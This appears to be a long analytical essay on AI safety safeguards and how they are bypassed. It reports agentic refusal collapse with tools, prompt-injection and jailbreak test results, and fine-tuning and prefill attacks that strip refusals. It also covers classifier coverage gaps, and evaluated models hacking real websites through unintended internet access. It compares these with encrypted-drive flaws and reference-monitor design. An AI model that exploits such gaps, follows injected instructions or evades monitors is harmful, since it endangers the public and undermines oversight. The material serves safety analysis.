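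Command R has the lowest score mainly because it seldom used its tools. It called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also tended not to use tools for harmless requests, so a developer who chose it for its low score would partly be choosing it for failing to do its job.

The comparison has a weakness. The prompts for agents named particular tools and the chat prompts didn't, so some of the difference may come from the wording and not from the tools. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by leaving the request alone and changing only the instructions and tools around it, one step at a time. They tested eight open-weight models, four of which appear here with the share of harmful requests that each refused:

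| Model | Ordinary chat | Told to use tools, but given none | Tools visible, told to answer in words | Tools visible, told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

Telling a model to behave like an agent made little difference to how often it refused. Refusals fell once the model was shown the tools, even when it was told to reply in words, and fell further when it was told to act. From the first column to the last, refusal rates fell for all eight models, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points.

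The eight models' refusal rates were much closer together in chat than with tools. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B have almost the same refusal rate in the first column, but in the last column Gemma refuses eight times as often. A developer who compared the two only in chat would have no reason to prefer either.

### Why tools weaken refusals

Rodríguez and colleagues found that when models use tools, their internal signals still contain information about whether a request is harmful, and that this information is about as easy to read as in chat. The threshold of apparent harm at which the models refused a request was fairly low in chat but considerably higher with tools. Refusals with tools were also easier to break, both when the researchers weakened the internal signals and when they attacked the models with altered prompts.

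*Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) gives a somewhat different account. With the same model and requests, refusals fell from 58% in a chat format to 3% in an agent format. The internal signal linked to refusal also separated harmful from harmless requests less cleanly in the agent format, scoring 0.834 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The two accounts are compatible, because a model can hold information about harm in one signal and use it poorly in another.

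When Gupta and colleagues restored the refusal signal to the level it had in chat, between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls disappeared, depending on the model. In most of those cases the model stopped using the tool, even though a safer call might have been possible. Strengthening the signal further removed nearly all the unsafe calls, but it also made the models worse at harmless work. The signal predicted unsafe calls fairly well in all five models, so it may be more useful for monitoring an agent than for controlling it.

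These experiments used open-weight models because researchers can examine their internals, and Rodríguez and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could. The strongest closed models might do better. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six of the leading models at the time, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in simulated workplaces such as a pharmaceutical company. In one part of the test, they used the system prompt to tell the model to check that each action was authorised before calling any tool. They still counted 219 cases in which a model refused in words but had made a forbidden call, roughly one in twenty of the attempts to misuse the models under that prompt.

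Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the final reply, after the tool calls were over, so the 219 cases may include some where the model looked up patient records, then identified the request as improper and declined to pass them on. That is much better than handing the records over, but the refusal would have come too late if the tool had sent money or deleted a file.

Cartagena and Teixeira also tried an outer layer designed for actions, using fixed rules that blocked forbidden tool calls before they ran. The six models attempted just as many forbidden calls as before, but all of them leaked less personal information. A developer can write such a rule without knowing whether the model will refuse, and the rule acts on the call itself, such as a transfer or a lookup. It can still miss harm that builds up over several calls that each look acceptable alone.

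### Claude at the keyboard

Some agents use a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed an "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse" in this kind of work. The examples included cases where the model knowingly helped, in small ways, with efforts to develop chemical weapons.

The system card for Opus 4.6 describes the test behind this, in which Anthropic had another AI model play a malicious user and gave Opus 4.6 an isolated computer with ordinary office programs. In one case Opus 4.6 put instructions for making a chemical weapon into a spreadsheet. In another it worked on the accounts of a group strongly implied to be a criminal gang. Some of this misuse was absent or much rarer when the model only exchanged text. Anthropic concluded that its standard training was "likely less effective in GUI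 settings", where the model works through a graphical interface.

This was a small pilot and Anthropic kept it out of its main scores, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, gave similar results, which suggests the weakness had gone unnoticed for at least one release. Anthropic found it only after giving its automated tester a new kind of access.

Anthropic also ran larger tests of whether Opus 4.6 would refuse malicious work as an agent, at first without any added safeguards:

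| Setting | Size of the test | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| General coding tools | 150 requests | 99.3% |
| Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product | 49 requests, 10 times each | 83.2% |
| Computer use | 112 tasks, twice each | 88.3% |

The requests differed between settings, so the table can't show which setting is the most dangerous. It does show that a company could truthfully report that its model refused 99.3% of malicious coding requests, while the same model failed on about one in six in another set.

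For Claude Code, Anthropic then added extra instructions to the system prompt and a reminder, whenever the model opened a file, to consider whether the file was malicious. Refusals rose to 99.6%, so the model complied in about 2 of 490 runs instead of about 82. It also completed slightly more legitimate tasks. Anthropic uses both additions there, but a developer who builds a different coding agent on Opus 4.6 doesn't get them automatically, just as a voter guide built on the developer interface doesn't get Claude's election banner.

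A cautious system prompt helps some models much more than others. When Gupta and colleagues added safety reminders, Gemma's divergence fell from 25% to 3% and Llama's from 37% to 11%, but Mistral's fell only from 25% to 23%.

Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email in the hope that the agent will follow them. The user's own request may be harmless, so a filter that checks only that request would miss the attack. Anthropic therefore also runs classifiers on what its agents read.

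How well Opus 4.6 resisted these attacks depended on what it was doing. In coding tests, an automated attacker reached none of its goals, even with 200 attempts at each and no added safeguards. In computer use, with the model reasoning at length, the attacker reached 78.6% of its goals within 200 attempts, and 57.1% after Anthropic added its safeguards. A company that tested only the coding agent would have missed this weakness. Anthropic expects real attackers to succeed less often, because the test used simple scenarios and hidden instructions that the model could always find.

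Later models have improved in some respects. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was safer as an agent than Claude Sonnet 4.6, especially against prompt injection. In Claude Code, it refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably. It also refused more of the legitimate ones, which matters to security staff who need the model to test their own systems.

### When a customer retrains the model

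In 2023 Qi and colleagues found that a small amount of fine-tuning could weaken a model's refusals, even when the training examples were harmless. A company that fine-tunes a model to write in its house style or sort insurance claims can therefore make it less cautious without intending to.

If the customer reaches the new model through the provider's developer interface, the provider's outer layers can still check requests and answers. But the refusal training has changed, and any safety tests the provider published describe the earlier version. Someone has to test the new model to know what it refuses.

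A provider can start by screening the training examples. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, it ran customers' examples through its moderation software and a checker based on GPT-4. For GPT-4o a year later, it also ran automated safety tests on the fine-tuned models and monitored how customers used them. A provider can also offer fine-tuning only for less capable models or only to customers it has vetted.

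Screening works best against obviously harmful examples. It helps less when innocent examples do the damage, because a checker has no reason to reject them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists several attempts to understand or prevent this. Its 2026 bibliography includes a study that traces the loss of refusals to similarity between the examples that taught the model to refuse and those the customer adds. Guardrails held up better when the two sets were less alike. If that holds generally, a provider could compare the sets to decide which customers' models need the closest testing.

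Deliberate attackers are harder to stop. Halawi and colleagues showed in *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024) that someone could fine-tune GPT-4 on examples that each looked harmless and get a model that almost always followed harmful instructions. The model also got past safety tests and classifiers. Inspecting the data and testing the result are still worthwhile because they catch accidents and careless attackers, but neither can prove that a fine-tuned model is safe. A provider with a very capable model therefore has good reason to care about who is allowed to fine-tune it.

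### Refusals that are a few words deep

Why should a little training undo so much? Part of the answer lies in how a model writes. It produces an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and chooses each token in light of the request and everything it has written so far. The probability of a whole answer to a given request is therefore a product:

P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

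Refusal training could make a harmful answer unlikely by lowering any of these factors. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) found that it mostly changes the first few. That is usually enough in ordinary use, because any competent model that begins an answer with "I can't help" will almost certainly go on to refuse.

If the first few words of an answer agree to a harmful request, the rest is likely to comply too, because safety training had little effect on the later tokens. This also helps explain why fine-tuning is so damaging. A customer's examples may teach the model to start every answer directly, and that small change to the opening words can be enough to remove the refusal.

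Anthropic has closed one route by which developers could exploit this. Developers used to be able to write the start of Claude's answer and have the model continue it, which had legitimate uses such as setting the format of a reply. Anthropic called this feature "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models" and removed it for Opus 4.6. That model was still somewhat vulnerable to invented conversation histories in which it appeared to have cooperated already, though less so than other models.

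Qi and colleagues tested two remedies. First, they trained a model on answers that start badly and then turn into refusals, so that it would learn to recover partway through. This made the model harder to exploit with several common attacks. Second, they fine-tuned with a penalty on changes to the probabilities of the opening tokens, which left the rest of the answer freer to change. A customer's model can then learn its new task while keeping more of its refusals.

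The second remedy suits a company that runs fine-tuning as a service, because the company controls the training and can apply the penalty for every customer. It does not protect against someone who has downloaded the weights and can fine-tune them without the penalty.

Others have since tried to make refusals deeper. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares training a model in stages with a standard method that uses preferred and rejected answers. Over a whole response, the staged method suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly in the three models tested. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. The models also resisted bad openings better. Further training could still remove these deeper refusals, though an attacker might need to do more of it.

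*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) uses signals already present inside the model to detect harmful text. If software interrupts a half-written answer and inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn, these signals clearly show whether the text so far is harmful, and they become clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. Software could use them to stop a harmful answer that the model didn't refuse at the start.

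That check is promising for a company that serves its own model, and it resembles the probe in Anthropic's newer classifier system. But although the signal is in the weights, the software that uses it to interrupt the answer is another outer layer, and a person running a downloaded copy can leave it out.

### Downloaded weights

Anyone who runs downloaded weights can leave out every outer safety layer. A publisher can release a classifier with the weights and recommend it, and many businesses will use it because they don't want their products to give dangerous answers, but someone with bad intentions can ignore it. The publisher has no account to close and no logs to review. If it finds a flaw after release, it can publish a better version but can't recall the copies people already have.

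Users of open models can also remove a model's refusals by accident. They often merge several models into one, and Hammoud and colleagues warned in a 2024 paper that one badly aligned model can make the merged model badly aligned too.

Open weights let a hospital run a model on its own computers without sending patients' data to anyone. They also let researchers examine a model's internals, which the studies of refusal signals described above depended on. The model's refusal rate is of limited use to a publisher weighing these benefits against the risk, because a determined person can train the refusals out. The publisher needs to know what an attacker could do with the model after that.

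Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested how capable an attacker could make them through fine-tuning. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, with web browsing, and separately in cybersecurity. The altered models still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High", the level of capability at which it requires stronger safeguards.

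OpenAI also asked whether the release would give people anything they couldn't already download. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly raise the biological capabilities of open models. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

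This is a much better test than counting refusals, because it assumes that the attacker will remove them. OpenAI also had training methods and computing power that few attackers could match. But the company was judging its own product, and attackers can keep improving a downloaded model for years, with training methods and tools that didn't exist when the publisher tested it.

Comparing the altered model with a fixed level of danger is the stronger of the two tests, because it shows whether the model is safe enough to publish. A comparison with other open models shows only how much danger one release adds. If every publisher checks that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, open models can reach a dangerous level in small steps without any single release looking important.

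### How quickly open models catch up

The result for gpt-oss is weak evidence about the open models of late 2026, which are far more capable. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap between open and closed models by taking an open model's score on a combined index of AI benchmarks and finding when a publicly available closed model first matched or beat it.

| Open-weight model | Score | Closed model that got there first | Lag when the weights came out | Lag on 3 December 2026 |
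|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China), the best overall | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, the best from the US | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days | 177 days |

The best closed model that day, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag in the last column grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, so it depends partly on when it is measured. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Earlier open models had lags in the same range when they came out, including 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached these scores sooner with models they kept private.

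The lag is roughly the time before someone can get similar general ability without the safety layer. Just over two months after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 with its biology safeguards, anyone with enough computing power could run a model with the same overall score and choose whether to use any safeguards.

However, an overall score doesn't measure knowledge of dangerous biology. Kimi K3.1 Pro might know much less than Fable 5.1 about the subjects those safeguards cover, or just as much. Finding out would require running a worst-case test like OpenAI's on the newer model.

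Safeguards on closed models still have some use, because most people won't run a very large model themselves, and a lag of a few months can give governments and laboratories time to prepare. But a company can't assume that a strong filter on its own service will keep an ability out of reach for long.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If people can train out refusals and leave off filters, a publisher can try to keep the model from learning the most dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested this idea by removing documents about dangerous biology from a language model's training text. It compared 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on the remaining text with models trained on the full text.

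The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous subjects than unfiltered models and did as well on unrelated ones. They also resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, about as much as 2,000 books. By the researchers' comparison, that was more than ten times better than existing defences added after the main training.

By contrast, a small amount of fine-tuning can weaken refusals, because a model trained to refuse still has the knowledge and an attacker only has to change whether it answers. If the model never learned the material, the attacker has to find good material and pay to train the model on it.

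The protection also stays with the weights, so it works in the app, on the developer interface, on a contractor platform and on a stranger's computer, and no setting can switch it off.

The experiment used a model of 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary science that the filter left in. A company also has to decide on the filter before the main training, the most expensive stage, so it can't easily correct a mistake afterwards.

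Filtering also suits some dangers better than others. Few people need detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so a general model loses little without it. But programmers need much of the same knowledge to secure computers that attackers need to break into them, so a model without it would be less useful to programmers. Filtering wouldn't have helped with Grok's altered photographs either, because the harm didn't depend on rare knowledge.

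The most important limit is that a filtered model can still use dangerous material if someone puts it into the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues found. A search tool might add such material. A company that serves the model itself can check what the search returns, but if someone downloads the model and connects it to a search engine, the publisher can't check the results.

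## What the cases share and where the comparison fails

In most of the storage and AI cases above, a protection worked reasonably well where it ran, but people could reach the data or the model through a part of the product it didn't cover. The last column of the table separates repairs that extended a protection to an uncovered part (coverage) from repairs that improved it where it already ran (strength).

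| Case | Protection advertised or measured | Path or part left out | Who found it | How long it lasted | What the repair addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFID drives, 2008 | 128-bit AES | The stored data | heise and c't | At least February to December 2008 | Coverage, in Digittrade's later models |
| USB sticks, 2010 | 256-bit AES, and for some a government certificate | The link between password and decryption | SySS | Start unclear; reported December 2009 | Coverage, if the updated sticks refuse the old string |
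| Self-encrypting SSDs | AES on all data | The link between password and key, on several models | Meijer and van Gastel | Until September 2019 for new BitLocker users, longer for others | Coverage, for newly encrypted drives |
| Verbatim's keypad drives | 256-bit AES and a lock after 20 wrong passcodes | Guessing on another computer | SySS | 2022 to at least October 2025 | Strength; the gap remained |
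| Grok's image limits | A block on revealing edits of real people | Grok's other interfaces | AI Forensics and Reuters | At least two weeks in January 2026 | Unknown |
| Claude's voting answers | Election safeguards in the Claude app | The developer interface, which lacks several of them | Anthropic, in reply to a nonprofit's test | Part of the design | Strength, in the app |
| Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers | Thousands of hours of attack tests | Contractor platforms | Anthropic | May 2025 to April 2026 | Coverage |
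| Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent | 99.3% refusal of malicious coding requests | Work through a screen, mouse and keyboard | Anthropic | At least two releases | Strength, in a later model |

Downloaded weights are not in the table because their publisher knows from the start that its filters won't run on other people's computers.

Outsiders found all four storage faults, since anyone can buy a drive and take it apart. They also found the gap in Grok's limits, which took little more than opening another app. But the public can't sign in to a contractor platform, and no outsider is known to have reported the missing classifiers there. A lack of complaints is therefore fairly good evidence that a consumer product has no such gap, but poor evidence that a company's internal routes have none.

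Two of the repairs were worth making but left an access path unguarded. Verbatim switched to a better way of using AES, but thieves could still guess the passcode offline. Anthropic gave the Claude app better voting data, but that doesn't improve a voter guide built on the developer interface.

### The weakest open path

Suppose that a product has several access paths, and that the protections on each path stop a certain share of harmful requests. For someone who knows how the paths compare and can choose among them:

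protection = the smallest share stopped on any path open to that person

A coverage gap is the extreme case of a weak path, since nothing is blocked on a path with no protection. Computer use was a weak path for Claude Opus 4.6, because its refusal training was present there but worked less well.

A company that looks at its traffic as a whole is more likely to calculate an average. Imagine that 99.9% of its traffic passes through a filter that stops 99% of harmful requests, and the other 0.1% passes through no filter. If harmful requests are spread across the paths in the same way as other traffic, the share stopped is:

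0.999 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.989, or 98.9%

Out of 100,000 harmful requests, 999 would get past the filter and 100 would take the open path, which bypasses it. Based on those figures, it would be sensible to work on the filter first. But if everyone with a harmful request takes the open path, the filter stops none of them.

Real cases will usually fall between these extremes. The next table shows what happens as more harmful requests move to the open path. It also compares two repairs, installing a much better filter that stops 99.9% of the harmful requests it checks but leaves the open path unfiltered, and extending the existing filter to every path.

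| Harmful requests on the open path | Stopped now | Stopped with the better filter | Stopped with the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.9% | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| 1% | 98.0% | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| 10% | 89.1% | 89.9% | 99.0% |
| 50% | 49.5% | 50.0% | 99.0% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 99.0% |

The two repairs are equally good when about 0.9% of harmful requests take the open path. Since 0.1% of all traffic takes that path, people with harmful requests need only be nine times as likely as other users to choose it for the repairs to be equal. Above that, closing the gap does more good than cutting the filter's misses by 90%, and it is probably cheaper.

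### When the weakest path matters less

The rule describes someone who is looking for the weakest path, knows where it is and can use it freely. A thief with a stolen drive comes close, having the whole device and being able to try every part of it.

A voter who asks Claude about a registration deadline is at the other extreme, because they aren't looking for the interface most likely to get it wrong. The best measure of harm is therefore an average across interfaces, weighted by where voters actually ask. This makes Anthropic's objection to the voting test stronger than it would be in a test of misuse. Worse voting answers in the developer interface don't affect people who use only the app, whereas people who wanted help with weapons could switch to the developer interface if it gave more.

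Grok's users were somewhere in between. Some wanted to humiliate a woman publicly under her own post and may not have bothered with the app once Grok's public account stopped making such pictures. Others only wanted the picture and could use the app instead.

For paths that are hard to reach, it helps to think about cost instead of the share of requests stopped:

cost of a path = effort to reach it + effort to defeat its protections + expected cost of getting caught

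A determined person takes the easiest path. Suppose that getting past the classifiers in a chat app takes 50 hours, roughly the average for the few people who answered all eight questions in Anthropic's public challenge. Suppose that getting a job on an unfiltered contractor platform takes 80 hours (an invented figure), and that the risk of getting caught is the same on both. The app is then the easier path, despite its filter. If the company improves the filter so that defeating it takes 100 hours, the job becomes easier, and the last 20 hours add no protection. A gap can therefore be unimportant for years and then become the main weakness because the company strengthened its other defenses.

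Thorough vetting makes a path harder to reach. Anthropic's own checks on a vaccine laboratory probably make an impostor work much harder to get access. But The Next Web reports that many of Anthropic's contractor vendors had no screening that could stop someone who wanted to make a known type of chemical or biological weapon.

Logging increases the risk of getting caught and may deter people who know about it. It can't prevent the first harmful answer, and it won't deter anyone for long if reviewers never see the records.

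Secrecy helps too, but it is hard to keep when many people use a path. If each of the 50,000 contractors had a one in 10,000 chance of noticing that the classifiers were off, about five would probably have noticed. Secrecy can also end for a whole line of products at once, as it did for drives with Innmax's chip when heise published its findings.

The rule underestimates the risk in one respect, because it treats each path separately. Someone could get most of a plan from one product and the missing details from another, without asking either for anything that looks very dangerous.

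### Where the comparison with drives breaks down

Encrypting the data with AES under a well-protected key would have permanently fixed the 2008 drives. But extending an AI product's classifier to every access path makes each path only as secure as the classifier, and people know much less about how strong a classifier is than about how strong AES is.

Cryptographers have spent almost thirty years attacking AES, a public algorithm that hasn't changed. Their best single-key attack on the full cipher would still take nearly three trillion years at a billion billion trials a second. An AI company, by contrast, keeps retraining its classifiers, so tests of an old version are only a rough guide to the current one. Most outsiders can study the classifiers only by sending requests to the product.

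Among the best published results for AI classifiers is the one for Constitutional Classifiers++, where attackers found no fully successful method in more than 1,700 hours. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for such cases: if something hasn't happened in *n* tries, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in *n*. Treating each hour as a separate try gives:

3 ÷ 1,700 ≈ 1 success per 570 hours

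That is about fourteen weeks of full-time work for one person. The classifiers may be much stronger than this suggests, and real attackers may be less skilled than the testers. But the test can't rule out a weakness that a patient attacker would find within months, whereas a thief has no realistic hope of breaking AES.

A classifier also has a harder task than a well-designed drive, which only has to check whether someone has the right password or tag. The classifier has to judge what a request is for, and a vaccine researcher and an attacker might ask exactly the same question. A stricter classifier will probably block more innocent people, whereas a stronger AES key doesn't lock out the drive's owner.

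The provider of a hosted model has advantages that a drive maker lacks. A thief can work on a stolen disk indefinitely without the maker finding out. A hosted provider receives every request, and can close an account or change a filter while someone is still trying to get past it. *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes malicious operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that included fraud, cyber operations and biological misuse. In each case Anthropic used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and where appropriate it shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies. The report covers only operations that Anthropic caught, so it doesn't show what share of misuse the company catches.

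Repairs are easier on a hosted service too. Anthropic could close the contractor gap on its own systems without contractors installing anything. Many BitLocker users had to re-encrypt their own disks, and some probably never learned that they should.

Even so, a provider with good records can miss a serious problem for a long time. thezvi points to an Anthropic evaluation in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic didn't notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to review old evaluations on a large scale. Anthropic has since extended its offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to best practices.

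None of these advantages applies to downloaded weights. Someone who runs a model on their own computer is in much the same position as a thief with a stolen drive, so the comparison with drives fits open models better than hosted ones.

The drive cases also involved false labels, whereas the contractor gap was a configuration error. Innmax knew that its chip didn't use AES on the data but kept advertising it with AES. Buyers had little to go on except the label because, as *Proprietary encryption strikes again* observes, an ordinary consumer is unlikely to have the chip's specifications. As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic didn't know about its gap and published the details after finding it.

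This difference affects both blame and the remedy. An honest label would have let the drive's buyers choose another product. Honesty alone couldn't have corrected Anthropic's February risk report, because the company believed what it had written. The company needed a way to discover that the classifiers weren't running. In both cases, people who relied on the claim lacked protection where they had reason to expect it.

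### Four chatbots with their safeguards on

A product with weak safeguards is open to misuse even if those safeguards cover every access path. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which evaluates federal policy for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, dated October 2026 and published in November, reports that all four produced feasible plans for attacks.

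GAO consulted experts and chose two scenarios, a bomb intended to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO picked the four most popular platforms as of April from usage statistics and randomly assigned two to each scenario. It reported the results under the letters A to D.

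Each platform produced its plan in less than 12 hours. GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were viable. The information wasn't new, but GAO found that the platforms could combine it into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months.

GAO's prompts triggered safeguards on every platform, including refusals, removal of information and account suspensions, but GAO got around them with common techniques. The safeguards covered these paths but were too weak, the reverse of the failure on Anthropic's contractor platforms. All four products would have passed a check that tested only whether safeguards were running. The account suspensions also suggest a limit to hosted providers' advantage over drive makers, since being able to ban a user doesn't guarantee that the user will stop.

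The tests don't show which company has the best safeguards. Each platform faced only one scenario, so their results may differ because one scenario was harder. GAO also cautioned that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The results also don't measure Anthropic's strongest classifiers, which deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because neither scenario involved such weapons.

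Still, the results affect how much a coverage gap matters. Someone who can get a workable plan from an ordinary chat app in an afternoon or two has no reason to spend weeks getting a contractor job. For topics where the guarded path is this weak, a company would gain more from strengthening its safeguards than from looking for routes that lack them. Bot Mutiny reports that company officials generally said they would keep improving safety.

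### Are partial layers worth having?

A partial layer is usually worth building when people can go around it, because many people who misuse a product don't try very hard. Even the Data Box's weak scrambling may have defeated most thieves, and the restriction on Grok's public account made public harassment harder.

Layers can also back each other up. Suppose that refusal training stops 90% of harmful requests on a path, and a classifier stops 99% of those that remain:

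0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

With both the classifier and refusal training in place, only one harmful request in 1,000 gets through. On a path without the classifier, refusal training may still stop 90%. That lets through 100 times as many requests, but it is much better than no protection. A company with several kinds of protection can therefore make a mistake in one without leaving a path completely open.

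The calculation is optimistic for two reasons. Someone who has found wording that gets past a model's refusals may have chosen it to get past the classifier too, so the classifier may stop a smaller share of those requests than usual. Two protections can also depend on the same part. Anthropic's blocking and its record of flags would normally back each other up, but on the contractor platforms one setting turned off both.

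A more serious argument against partial layers is that they can encourage people to take risks they would otherwise avoid. A buyer who trusts an AES label may put medical records on the drive. A company that believes its classifiers run everywhere may release a more capable model, or give more people access to it, than it would if it knew about the gap. A partial layer could then increase total harm, even though it stops some misuse.

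Developers should keep a partial layer and describe its coverage accurately. For example, Anthropic wrote that its expanded monitoring covered "most other forms" of internal agent use, so a reader could see that some forms were not covered and ask about them.

Naming a gap can show attackers where to go, so a company has good reason to close it before publishing the details, as Anthropic did with the contractor platforms, and to tell an outside reviewer about it in the meantime. But that risk doesn't justify claiming that a safeguard covers the whole system. A company could write that its classifiers run "in the chat app and on the developer interface" without helping attackers much, and a customer who reaches the model through a cloud reseller would know to ask whether they run there too.

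## How computer security checks that a guard cannot be bypassed

Anthropic's February 2026 report shows that a company can be wrong about which parts of its own product a safeguard covers. Operating system designers have faced the same problem since the 1970s, because a program can reach a file in many ways and any of them might lack a permission check. Some of their methods for finding missing checks also work on AI products.

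### The reference monitor

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out how to make that safe. Anderson and his panel of specialists worried most about a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write programs, and whom locks and guards around the building would not stop.

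A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program. It compares each attempt with a list of what the program's user may do, such as read a certain file but not change it. Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that does this, and showed how GCOS III, an operating system of the time, failed all three.

| Demand | What an auditor has to establish | How GCOS III failed |
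|---|---|---|
| Always invoked | Every route to the protected data, and the check on each one | The hardware's memory check was off while most of the operating system ran, even when it was working for a user |
| Tamper-proof | Who and what can change the check, its settings or its list of permissions | Testers had already broken in several times |
| Small enough to verify | That people can analyse and test all of it | It had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions |

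Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study, Volume 2* applies the check to the operating system itself. According to Anderson, if a system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism, so they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify.

Anthropic's "internal use" mark, which turned off the company's classifiers, was an exemption of this kind. Under Anderson's rule, all software that could attach the mark was part of the safeguard. An auditor following the rule would have asked for a list of everything that used the mark, and that list should have included the contractor platforms.

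Anderson put little trust in "tiger teams", groups hired to break into a system. He wrote that if a team failed, which he had never known to happen, people could conclude only that "the security state of the system is unknown". He was right that such tests can't show that a system is secure. But his conclusion is slightly too harsh for AI classifiers, because 1,700 hours of unsuccessful attacks do suggest that similar attackers would find the same path difficult.

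The reference monitor also depends on safeguards outside it. Anderson assumed that other measures protected the building and the communication lines. He also assumed that the system had correctly identified each user, so even a perfect monitor would admit someone with a stolen password.

### Searching Linux for missing checks

Anderson wanted designers to build security in from the start and prove each stage of the design correct. Most operating systems weren't built that way. Around 2001, programmers were adding a framework called Linux Security Modules to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They inserted permission checks by hand at many points in existing code, so they could easily miss a place that needed one.

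An operating system can put all its security checks at the boundary where programs ask the kernel for services, which gives an auditor one place to inspect. But a check there can examine only the request, and the kernel might act on a different file by the time it carries the request out. Placing checks beside each operation reduces that risk but gives the auditor far more places to inspect.

Three researchers at IBM tried two ways of finding missing checks. Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, examined the code without running it. They chose the types of object through which programs reach the kernel's protected data, including files, running tasks and network connections. Their software labelled each object "unchecked" where a function first obtained it, and a permission check changed the label to "checked". Functions that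 read or changed an object's contents would accept only a checked one:

obtain file (unchecked) → permission check → file (checked) → read file: no warning

obtain file (unchecked) → read file: warning

An existing tool called CQUAL followed the labels from function to function and reported every mismatch. The kernel had too many objects to label by hand, so the researchers modified a compiler to find them and wrote scripts to add most of the labels. They ran the analysis on four parts of Linux 2.4.9.

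| Part of the kernel | Warnings at first | Warnings after excluding harmless functions |
|---|---|---|
| File system | 73 | 37 |
| Memory management | 18 | 14 |
| Networking | 431 | 73 |
| Communication between processes | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 524 | 126 |

Most of the 524 warnings were false alarms. The researchers reviewed the functions involved and judged 19 harmless, such as those that only counted how many programs were using an object. Excluding these functions removed about three-quarters of the warnings. The researchers were surprised to find only "a couple" of exploitable faults. If that means two, the tool gave 262 warnings for each one.

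The researchers confirmed one of these faults by exploiting it. The kernel checked permission for one file and then looked the file up again before acting, so the target could change between the check and the second lookup. Linux's developers fixed this in later versions.

Other warnings concerned writes that the kernel started itself. The kernel checked permission each time a user's program wrote to a file, but some of its own writes skipped that check. A skipped check isn't necessarily a security hole, but it deserves attention in AI companies too, where staff tools and automated tests may reach a model without going through the route customers use.

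The method could miss faults in several ways. It left out global variables, which made up less than 2% of the objects. It also assumed that programs could reach protected data only through the chosen types of object. If the code reused a checked object's name for a new object, the tool could carry over the old label and miss a fault. The basic version showed only that some check had taken place, so it could miss a program that checked for permission to read and then wrote.

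### Watching the checks as they run

*Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* (Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang, 2002) describes the researchers' other method, which was to log sensitive operations in the running kernel and the permission checks that went with them. They assumed that the developers had put most of the checks in the right places, so unusual checks on an operation probably meant a mistake.

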